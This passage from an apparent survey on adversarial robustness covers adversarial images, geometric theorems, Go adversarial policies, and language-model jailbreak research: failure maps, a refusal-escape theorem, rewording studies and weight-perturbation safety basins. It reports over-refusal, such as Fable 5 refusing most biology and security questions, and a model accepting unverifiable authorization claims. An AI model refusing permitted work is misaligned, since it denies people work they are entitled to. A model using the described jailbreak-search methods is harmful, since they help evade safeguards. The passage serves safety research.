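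Alternatively, the context may appear in the input during use but never in the training data. Networks that follow the rule can then fill a substantial volume, but they earn the same reward on every training example as networks that break it, so the reward gives training no reason to favor them. The developer needs data that distinguish the two kinds, or some other reason for training to favor the safe networks. More room around the safe networks would not solve this problem.

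## Small changes to inputs in image classifiers and game-playing programs

The proofs don't establish how steeply a real network's behavior changes, which researchers have studied longest in image classifiers. A classifier is a simple policy in which the situation is a picture, the action is a label, and a wrong label stands in for harm. In nearly all of this work, researchers keep the network's weights fixed and change only the picture.

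### How to find an adversarial image

Training adjusts weights by computing the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The same calculation can be run on the picture instead of the weights. It then gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that would raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack that takes a single step. For a picture x with the correct label y, and a network with weights θ and loss J, the altered picture is

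x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The attack changes every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever increases the loss. Later attacks take many smaller steps and bring the image back within the permitted distance of the original whenever a step takes it outside.

Their best-known example uses a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google. They set ε to 0.007, which matches the smallest brightness difference an 8-bit image file can record. People can't see the change, but GoogLeNet labels the new picture a gibbon, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes.

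Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to the attack because they are too close to linear, not because they are too irregular, as researchers had suspected. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, the attack shifts the total by ε · m · n, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than ε. A color picture 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 inputs, so at ε = 0.007 the attack shifts the total by about 1,054 times the size of a typical weight. If each input instead moves up or down at random by the same amount, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total typically changes by less than three times the size of a typical weight.

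The difference between random and chosen changes also shows up in training. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger ε of 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white. People can still read the digits at that level, but the network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits. Training on randomly altered digits made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training a larger network on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%. This did not increase errors on ordinary digits, which averaged 0.78%, compared with 0.94% for the original network without this training.

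### Theorems about high dimensions

Four years later, two groups asked whether any classifier could avoid errors close to ordinary inputs. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, introduced a task simple enough to analyze exactly. Each data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on.

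A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on another 20 million, which puts its error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence. A search along the surface of the inner sphere, where every point is a legitimate input with a known label, then found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. The closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With a limit of one error in a million, this network is acceptable in the tolerant sense but not in the strict one.

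Gilmer and colleagues then proved that errors on the sphere have to be close. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

−Φ⁻¹(μ) / √n,

whatever the classifier is and however its errors are arranged. This is the flat-boundary formula again, with σ equal to 1/√n, the typical size of one coordinate of a random point on the sphere. The arrangement that keeps errors farthest away is a single round cap. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a cap that covers even 1% of the surface must reach almost to the equator. With n = 500, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 for one in 10 million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles their distance.

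The theorem assumes that the data are spread evenly over the sphere, but photographs are not. To check how much this matters, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors for MNIST that contains 1% of the digits, yet whose average distance from a digit is 6.59. An ordinary network they trained made fewer errors, 0.7%, but the average distance to the nearest one was only 1.3. Geometry therefore permits a classifier of handwritten digits to have much larger margins than that network had.

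Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, made a weaker assumption. They let the pictures in a class follow any distribution with a bounded density, and write U for its highest density relative to an even spread over all possible pictures. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they consider any label that the classifier gives to at most half of all possible pictures. A random picture from that class is then either mislabeled already or within distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

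1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If U = 1, meaning the class is spread evenly over all possible pictures, a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of pictures. By comparison, two small color images with 3,072 values can be up to about 55 apart.

But the bound depends heavily on U. If a class occupies only half the range of each of the 3,072 values, its density is 2^3,072 times that of an even spread, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 18. Real photographs are far more concentrated, because neighboring pixels tend to match. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that nobody can know the exact limits for real images, and they call the question in their title ill-posed.

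They also show that a large number of dimensions is not enough to cause the problem. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions by b², but it multiplies both the change needed to fool every possible classifier and the length of the picture itself by exactly b. Fooling a classifier is therefore as hard as before, relative to the picture's length. They then compared enlarged digits, with 3,136 values each, with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten categories, with 3,072 values each. Classifiers of the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the photographs, which lowers U.

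A change of label also need not be a catastrophe. Shafahi and colleagues point out that a classifier can escape their bounds by answering "don't know" on most of the space. An attacker could still make the classifier less useful by pushing it into that answer. But if declining to answer is acceptable, as it is under Hubinger's broad definition, the attacker has done no serious harm. The wide safety margin that Christiano proposed works the same way.

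Even with such a margin, geometry limits how far many pictures can be from harmful behavior. An inequality behind their theorem implies that if a share v of all possible pictures produces harmful behavior, at least half of all pictures lie within −Φ⁻¹(v)/√(2π) of that harmful region. For a share of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, that distance is only about 8.5. But nearly all possible pictures look like static, so the inequality doesn't determine how close the harmful region comes to photographs.

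*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies the same kind of geometry to a common type of image network with random weights. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere result a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible, and says the result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

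### Errors in random noise

Ford and colleagues added bell-curve noise to real photographs, so they knew the distribution of the noise exactly and didn't have to assume one for the photographs. For each picture, they found the noise level at which a classifier mislabels it 1% of the time, searched for the nearest error, and compared its distance with the distance the flat-boundary formula predicts. They tested several classifiers of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Most results were close to the prediction. The network with adversarial training differed most, with errors farther away than predicted.

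One of their pictures is again a panda. Adding random noise with a typical length of about 31 makes an ImageNet classifier call it a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. If the boundary between the two labels were flat, the nearest image labeled "miniature poodle" would be 0.246 away, and their search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the classifier called the panda an indri, a kind of lemur. So an error that random noise produces once in a thousand tries can be more than 100 times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is.

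These measurements are evidence against the squiggles that Yudkowsky described, at least at this scale. A boundary that wound between ordinary pictures and noisy ones could put errors closer than a flat boundary would, but on the whole Ford and colleagues didn't find errors that close. Their search may have missed the nearest errors, and some of the two-dimensional slices they drew through the space of pictures show more complicated shapes. Even so, a nearly flat boundary explains most of how close the errors were.

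Their result also implies that a method that moves errors farther from an input should make errors rarer in noise. Randomized smoothing, a method of proving robustness, relies on the same link. Ford and colleagues found that several published defenses brought no improvement in noise. Other researchers had already shown that those defenses merely hid the gradient from attackers. Errors in noise are also hard to remove. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures got 99.9% of its training pictures right but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise.

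### Whether larger networks remove the errors

Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky was that networks might simply have been too small and had too little data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave the part about size a precise form. Fitting n training examples takes roughly n adjustable parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. They proved that fitting the examples smoothly takes about n × d, where d is the number of dimensions of each input. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, which is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, a network with p parameters that fits the data must have

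L ≥ √(nd/p).

The proof is a counting argument about training examples randomly labeled +1 or −1. When the dimension d is high, a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data, so it can't easily be +1 on one large group of points and −1 on another. The chance that a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so if p is below about nd/L², probably none of them fits.

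Bubeck and Sellke assume that the labels contain some noise, that the network fits the data more closely than the noise would justify, and that the inputs are distributed like points on a sphere or draws from a bell curve. Without the last assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves only that L is at least about √(n/p), so a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. Other researchers have extended the law from squared error to common classification losses, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026).

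Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments, in a discussion they call highly speculative. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so d should be an effective dimension, which is hard to estimate. For MNIST, they estimated that a robust network would need 1 million to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy on attacked digits jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, they estimated 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, but the robust networks of the time had only 100 million to 1 billion. If the ImageNet estimate is right, Christiano's diagnosis was correct for ImageNet at the time.

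The law gives a size below which smooth fitting is impossible, but a network above that size may still fail. Training might not find the smooth solution, or the solution might be smooth on the training pictures and wrong on new ones. Experiments have to settle this. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set. They adversarially trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Larger networks, more pictures and more realistic pictures all helped. The improvements were regular enough for Bartoldson and colleagues to fit curves that predict the results of new training runs.

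Their best network, trained on 500 million pictures, labeled 93.68% of ordinary test pictures correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones, about 3 points more than the previous record. By their projections, accuracy on attacked pictures levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect artificial pictures. Reaching that level would require about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, close to a billion times as many as their best network needed. They estimate this would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the day about 3,000 years.

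Some of the remaining errors come from flawed test pictures. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network and often couldn't name the original object either. The attack had turned some animals into convincing pictures of other animals. If people would get all the other pictures right, their average score on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, almost exactly where the curves level off. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid. Without those pictures, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%, still a gap of about 17 points.

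*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects the results of 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every model with the same four attacks. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The table gives the most robust model for each set of pictures and, in the last column, the best classifier without protection against attacks.

| Pictures | Largest change per pixel value | Robust model, attacked pictures | Robust model, ordinary pictures | Best ordinary classifier, ordinary pictures |
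|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

Making a classifier robust usually makes it less accurate. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average than ordinary models of the same design, although one was slightly more accurate. The loss can be larger when images are altered in ways that don't resemble the attack. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training helped a CIFAR-10 classifier with blur and noise, but its accuracy on pictures with severely altered contrast was 55%, compared with 85% for an ordinary network.

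Christiano was right that size and data matter, but his prediction that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough of both has not come true for color photographs. By the 2024 estimates, CIFAR-10 alone would need more computing power than any real project could use, as Yudkowsky expected. Those estimates assume that training methods stay the same, and Bartoldson and colleagues themselves call for more efficient ones. The benchmark also tests a harder property than the one Christiano cared most about. It requires the right label at every point near a photograph, even when the photograph is close to the border between two categories, whereas his wide safety margin would only have to keep out disasters.

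### Errors farther from ordinary pictures

A classifier that resists small changes can still mislabel pictures farther from its training data. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched a person's choice between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people did so at least 85% of the time.

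The 50% average for the four classifiers is weaker evidence against them than it appears. When two classifiers disagree and a person must pick one of their answers, exactly one classifier agrees with the person, so the average has to be 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues conclude that developers should measure robustness and agreement with people separately. Adversarial training reduces errors on the pictures it covers, but other errors remain that an attacker can look for.

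### Unusual positions in Go

Failure is clearer in the board game Go, where a program either wins or loses. The best programs have also been far stronger than any human for years, so weak overall play can't explain their failures. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it plays Go badly enough that human amateurs can beat it.

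The opponent wins by setting up a small group of stones and letting KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. The opponent then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo rates its position as almost certainly won until shortly before the opponent captures the whole ring and wins the game. The trick also worked on other strong programs that the opponent had never trained against. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned it and beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

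KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One alternated many times between training a new attacker and retraining the program against it, and the other replaced the program's network with one of a different design. Retraining preserved the program's strength in ordinary play and stopped some of the attacks it had trained on. But newly trained attackers beat all three defenses, winning about nine games in ten against the version that KataGo's developers had retrained. Most of the reliable attacks were new variations on the ring. The program had learned to handle the examples but not the general rule for when a ring of stones is in danger.

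The losing positions differ from typical ones by dozens of stones, since a ring takes many moves to build, whereas the altered panda is close to the original image. They are close to ordinary positions only in the sense that an opponent, who chooses every second move, can steer the game there. Ordinary opponents almost never do. Jailbreaks of language models often rely on unusual inputs in a similar way. This complicates the tolerant sense of "acceptable", because the failure rate depends on who supplies the situations. With the same weights, KataGo almost never loses to people but loses nearly every game to one particular weak opponent.

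### Close in situations, not in weights

These attacks don't change the policy, so they show how close bad inputs are to good ones, or how easily an opponent can reach a bad input, but not how close bad policies are to good ones. Retraining does change the policy. When retraining stops an attack, it shows that some other set of weights handles that attack, but the new weights could be close to the old ones or far away.

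An experiment by Gilmer and colleagues connects the two. They trained a simpler network on the two-spheres task, one whose boundary is always an ellipsoid described by 500 numbers. This network makes no errors if all 500 numbers lie between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. The error-free settings therefore form a solid block with flat sides, with no harmful settings interleaved. Training ended inside the block when data was unlimited, but with a million examples it ended outside, with most of the 500 numbers out of range. The estimated error rate was still below one in 10 billion, because the effects of numbers that were too high and too low almost always canceled out.

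They then started the network inside the block, where it made no errors, and continued training. Within 1,000 steps a search could find errors again, while the average loss on test data kept falling. The loss rewards confidence as well as correct answers. Leaving the block made the network more confident on typical points but also introduced errors too rare to affect the average.

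## How close harmful answers lie to ordinary prompts in language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developers trained it not to give, such as working malware. Only the input changes, as with the altered panda, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two prompts as there is between two pictures.

### Distance between prompts

Changing a few words in a prompt can change what is being requested, whereas slightly changing a photograph's pixels leaves its subject the same. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that name the same event or institution, where one is a request for a factual explanation and the other is a request for advocacy or persuasion. Two requests can also mean the same thing but share hardly any words. Measuring distance by the number of changed words therefore places some harmful requests close to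 harmless ones and some paraphrases far apart.

Researchers can instead measure meaning with an encoder, a separate network that turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get lists that point in similar directions, and a similarity score measures how closely the directions match, up to a maximum of 1. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, accepted a rewording as a paraphrase only if its similarity to the original was at least 0.60. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) uses a coarser three-step scale: a rewording keeps every entity, event and action, drops one of them, or drops any number of them. Both methods depend on how well another model captures meaning.

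A third option is to compare prompts by the internal numbers the tested model computes as it processes them. Researchers can vary these numbers continuously, as they can with pixels. But most of the resulting values don't correspond to any text, so a user may be unable to trigger a failure that is close by this measure.

The same prompt can get different responses even with random sampling turned off. When *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reran prompts this way, only 12% to 58% of the responses were exactly the same as before, because the way a server groups requests changes the rounding in its calculations. The verdict on whether the model had refused flipped in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. A few percent of flips after a tiny change of wording may therefore be only this noise.

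### Maps of failing prompts

In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) placed each prompt on a map instead of measuring distances between individual prompts. One axis is how indirectly the prompt makes its request, from a plain question to a metaphor or hypothetical. The other is how much authority the writer claims, from none to that of an expert or administrator. A language model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 on both axes, and a 25 × 25 grid divides the map into 625 cells.

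Two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then score the tested model's answer from 0 to 1 in ten categories of harm, such as fraud, malware and self-harm. The highest of the ten scores is the Alignment Deviation:

Q(p) = max over categories c of JudgeScore_c(p).

A cell counts as failing if its score is above 0.5. An automated search started from 100 prompts and made 15,000 altered ones, keeping only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, so the maps show the worst behavior found in each cell, not how often the model fails there.

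| Model | Cells with a prompt | Failing cells | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 (94%) | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 (64%) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Llama-3-8B's map is almost entirely one failing region, crossed by a few narrow strips with lower scores. GPT-5-Mini's map has no failing region. GPT-OSS-20B's map has failing and safe cells interspersed, and Munshi and colleagues infer that small changes to a prompt can switch this model between safe and failing responses.

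The mosaic could have causes other than interleaving. The grid ignores topic, so neighboring cells may hold requests for quite different things. The pattern also depends on the search method. With the same budget of 15,000 queries, a rival method called PAIR filled 395 cells of GPT-OSS-20B's map, of which only 73 (18%) failed. Another method, GCG, filled 217 cells and found no failures. A safe cell is therefore one where a particular search found no failure, and some of the mosaic may reflect where the search did well.

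The grid also can't show structure smaller than one cell, which spans 4% of each axis. If a straight border divided failures from non-failures across a full grid, only 25 of the 1,200 pairs of neighboring cells (about 2%) would contain one of each, compared with about 46% if failures were scattered at random at GPT-OSS-20B's rate. Counting these mixed pairs would show how ragged the border is at this scale, but estimating the uncertainty exponent would require repeating the measurement at ever smaller scales with the request held fixed.

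Random errors by the judges probably matter less. Keeping the highest score in each cell also keeps any false alarm, but the same judges gave no failing score in 15,000 queries to GPT-5-Mini. A bias that both judges share would be harder to notice. GPT-5-Mini's highest score is also exactly 0.50 under every search method, which is odd. Munshi and colleagues weight the judges' safe-or-unsafe votes and their probability scores equally. If the final score is a plain average of the two, an answer that both judges vote safe can never exceed 0.5. The apparent ceiling might then come from the formula, although the absence of failing cells would still be a good result.

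Munshi and colleagues tested five more models with 3,000 queries per run, and all five had failing cells. The average number of failing cells over three runs ranged from 71 for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 146 for Mistral Large 3. Mistral's count had a standard deviation of 77 between runs, so a single map of that model is unreliable.

They also argue that no defense can remove these failing regions if it rewrites prompts continuously and leaves safe prompts unchanged. Suppose the harm score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the defense stretches distances by a factor of at most K. After rewriting, a failing prompt at distance d from a safe one then scores at least 0.5 − L · K · d. They estimate L at 6.75 and K at 13 or more, so the bound falls below zero and guarantees nothing once d exceeds about 0.006. In their experiments on Llama-3-8B, a paraphrasing defense left 70% of the failing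 cells still failing, while a rewriter guided by written principles left 27%.

### The refusal-escape theorem

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, look for a mathematical explanation. They treat a prompt as the list of numbers the model receives for its words, so that it can vary continuously. One direction of change in these numbers, g, moves the model fastest from refusing toward answering. Some directions change how harmful the model represents the request as being. The refusal-escape direction is what remains of g after subtracting the part that lies along those directions. If nothing remains, a small change can weaken the refusal only by making the model represent the request as less harmful. Otherwise, a small change can move the model toward answering while it still represents the request as harmful.

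They trace escape directions to several parts of the network, including its normalization steps and the connections that carry information past each layer. To cancel these directions, the network's main adjustable parts must behave in one particular way on harmful prompts, and in some other way on benign prompts to keep the model useful. By the theorem, if the two required behaviors differ as functions, no single set of weights can satisfy both exactly.

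The proof relies on a property of analytic functions, which equal a power series around every point. If two analytic functions agree throughout any small region, they agree everywhere on the connected region that contains it. Meeting the harmful-prompt requirement exactly therefore also fixes the network's behavior on benign prompts, and that behavior is wrong.

The theorem depends almost entirely on the word "exactly". Suppose a function must equal 0 for every x between −2 and −1, where requests are harmful, and 1 for every x between 1 and 2, where they are benign. No analytic function can do this, because an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. But 1/(1 + e^(−20x)) is analytic and stays within about 2 billionths of the target on both intervals. The theorem therefore places no limit on an overseer who tolerates even a tiny error.

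A non-analytic function can meet even the exact requirement. The function max(0, x + 1)/2 − max(0, x − 1)/2, which a network with two ReLU units can compute, equals 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. Chen, Liu and Cao apply the theorem to such networks only inside a region where no unit switches on or off, which rules this solution out. Real prompts are also isolated points, because text is made of whole words. An analytic function can take any chosen values at finitely many points, just as some polynomial passes through any finite set of points with different x values. The theorem depends on requiring correct behavior across whole regions of inputs, and most of those inputs match no text.

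The theorem also applies whether the harmful and benign regions are close together or far apart, so it isn't evidence of interleaving. Distance matters for the approximate version, because an S-shaped curve like the one above needs a steepness of about 13.8/w to rise from 0.1% to 99.9% across a gap of width w. Halving the gap therefore doubles the required steepness. Chen, Liu and Cao acknowledge that they have not proved every real model meets the theorem's condition, and that weakening escape directions may be enough in practice.

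Their experiments cover five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and five published attack methods, with 100 pairs of prompts for each combination of model and attack. Each pair has a harmful prompt that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. Adding blank positions where an attacker's extra words would go in the harmful prompt produced a clear escape direction. This is less surprising given that they had defined the harm-related direction from the prompt without blanks, so any effect of the new positions on refusal counts as an escape.

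The researchers then moved in a straight line from each refused prompt to its jailbreak version. Many prompts produced a harmful answer within the first 5% of the path, and a substantial share did so within the first half. This seems to put failures very close to refused prompts, but the intermediate points are numerical blends of the two prompts, not texts. A model's normalization steps also amplify weak inputs, so an extra word at 5% of its normal strength may have far more than 5% of its normal effect.

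Along these paths, escape directions accounted for nearly all the movement toward answering. The setup again favors the result, because Chen, Liu and Cao assign only one direction to perceived harm in a space with many thousands of dimensions. They propose comparing successful jailbreaks with failed attempts and harmless edits, which would test whether escape directions are specific to jailbreaks.

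### Random rewording

Testing actual prompts gives a more direct measurement. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) reworded 65 harmful requests that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused, 25 times each. The rewordings followed patterns common in jailbreak research, but Heverin did not use the models' answers to choose the next attempt. These rewordings are therefore closer to random steps than to a deliberate search for the wording most likely to produce a harmful answer.

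GPT-4o gave at least part of a harmful answer to 4.4% of the rewordings, and GPT-4.1 to 5.3%. If every rewording had been equally likely to draw such an answer, about 67% of GPT-4o's prompts and 74% of GPT-4.1's would have drawn at least one in 25 tries. The actual shares were 28% and 32%, so these answers cluster around certain prompts. The prompts that drew any harmful answers did so on about one rewording in six. Most prompts had none nearby, at least among the rewordings Heverin tried.

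The content requested mattered more than the wording. Requests for the text of ransomware notes succeeded after 16% of rewordings with GPT-4o and 24% with GPT-4.1, but requests for malware code never did. Some of these failures may be mild, because several rewordings asked only for a general or non-operational description, which can be reasonable to give. Both models are also well behind current ones.

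### The effort a jailbreak takes

Newer models are harder to jailbreak, at least in the areas their developers care about most. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts try to jailbreak models before and after release. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. Protection can also be uneven within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker says their team needed about 5 hours to get answers to a narrow set of requests about biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker credits the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards, not to greater capability.

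A model can take 40 times as much effort to break while its failures stay about as close as before. If failures in random noise became 40 times rarer, falling from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 40,000, the flat-boundary formula would put the nearest failure only about 31% farther away. This is only an illustration, because testers don't search at random and text isn't Gaussian noise.

Much of the protection also comes from classifiers, separate programs that developers run to check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 but with stricter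 safeguards. Finding no failures in a search does not show that there are none, and estimating how rare they are requires further assumptions.

The model's own refusals have not improved as steadily. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke Anthropic's usage policy, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. By contrast, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These tests don't depend on finding an unusual prompt, so even a failure rate of about 1% does not meet the strict sense of "acceptable".

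The biosecurity organization SecureBio tested OpenAI's newest flagship model with and without its outer safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without biological classifiers rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. The updated variant without classifiers refused every such request, as the versions with full safeguards had done both before and after the update. A model's refusals can therefore change almost completely between two closely related versions. Fine-tuning that weakens refusals can cause a similarly large change.

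### Harmless requests near harmful ones

A developer can block more jailbreaks by refusing more requests, but some of those requests will be harmless. The number of these over-refusals gives only a rough idea of how many harmless requests lie near harmful ones, because the developer may have deliberately set a wide safety margin.

Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks than earlier ones, and it accepts that its classifiers will block some benign or borderline uses. This is Christiano's proposal in practice. For most users the inconvenience is small. Anthropic said of the earlier Fable 5 that its safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, in which case another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

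Refusals are a much bigger problem for people whose work lies near the line between acceptable and harmful requests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the evaluation company Vals AI. It also refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects. A safety margin that hardly affects an average session can therefore remove most of a model's value to a biologist. Such a policy may behave acceptably but earn too little reward to count as high-performing.

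Models refuse some harmless prompts because they distinguish them poorly from harmful ones, not because the two are truly close. *Safety for Whom?* includes harmless phrases with alarming words, such as "liquidate assets" in a discussion of venture capital. Training on pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts sharply reduced refusals of the harmless ones, while refusals of the harmful ones stayed high. This shows that the model could learn to separate prompts with similar wording.

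*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares system prompts that tell a model to put safety first. These prompts mainly change how readily the model refuses, and do less to improve its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. On cybersecurity tests for coding agents, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. For Claude Opus 5, by contrast, Anthropic reported high rates of harmless answers and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

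Anonto and colleagues tried to measure how consistently models refuse or accept paraphrases. They used paraphrasing to expand 2,000 prompts that they took to be harmless into a set of about 10,000. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the set. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, and scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and the accepted ones. The score was high for 41% of Mistral's refusals but only 0.4% of Qwen's, so models with similar refusal rates can behave differently. However, the score doesn't measure how close the nearest accepted paraphrase is. Some of the refusals may also have been justified, because the set included paraphrases that automatic safety checks rated in the middle of the risk scale.

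Dual-use requests, which serve both defense and attack, are harder because people disagree about where to draw the line. A programmer may search source code for security flaws to fix them, and an intruder may do the same to exploit them. Fable 5's safeguards blocked such searches for general users. With Opus 5, Anthropic began to allow them but still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, a method attackers use more often. The same request, with the same possible harm, was blocked in June and allowed in July.

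For these requests, a programmer and an intruder can type the same words, so the distance between harmful and harmless can be zero. Anthropic therefore checks who is asking, and gives vetted organizations access to Mythos 5.1 with looser safeguards than Fable 5.1 has. Claims of authorization in the prompt are a poor substitute for such checks, and Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable ones somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

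## Experiments that change a model's weights

Developers change a model's weights when they round them to save memory or when they fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Each change produces a new policy near the old one, so experiments with these changes give more direct evidence than jailbreaks do about whether acceptable policies have unacceptable neighbors.

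Most of these experiments define harm narrowly. Researchers give the model a list of harmful requests and report the attack success rate, the share it answers instead of refusing. This tests acceptability only in the tolerant sense, because a model that refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used list, could still answer up to about 0.6% of similar requests (at 95% confidence).

### Random changes and the safety basin

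The usual way to map a model's surroundings comes from *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It starts from a safety-trained model with weights θ and picks a random direction d, scaled to a standard length. The researchers then move the weights along d by various amounts α and measure the attack success rate S at each stop:

f(α) = S(θ + α · d).

Plotting f against α gives one slice through the landscape, and using two random directions gives a surface. Around a safety-trained model, the attack success rate stays low over a range of α and then jumps. Peng and colleagues called the region where the rate stays low a safety basin.

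Peng and colleagues also turned the plots into a score, VISAGE, which averages 100 − S over the sampled points where S is below 100%. A high score means that the model keeps refusing across a wide range of weight changes. The score can distinguish models that perform similarly on an ordinary test. The four models they compared had attack success rates between 0.19% and 2.5% on AdvBench (1 to 13 of the 520 requests), but differed in how far their weights could be changed before they stopped refusing.

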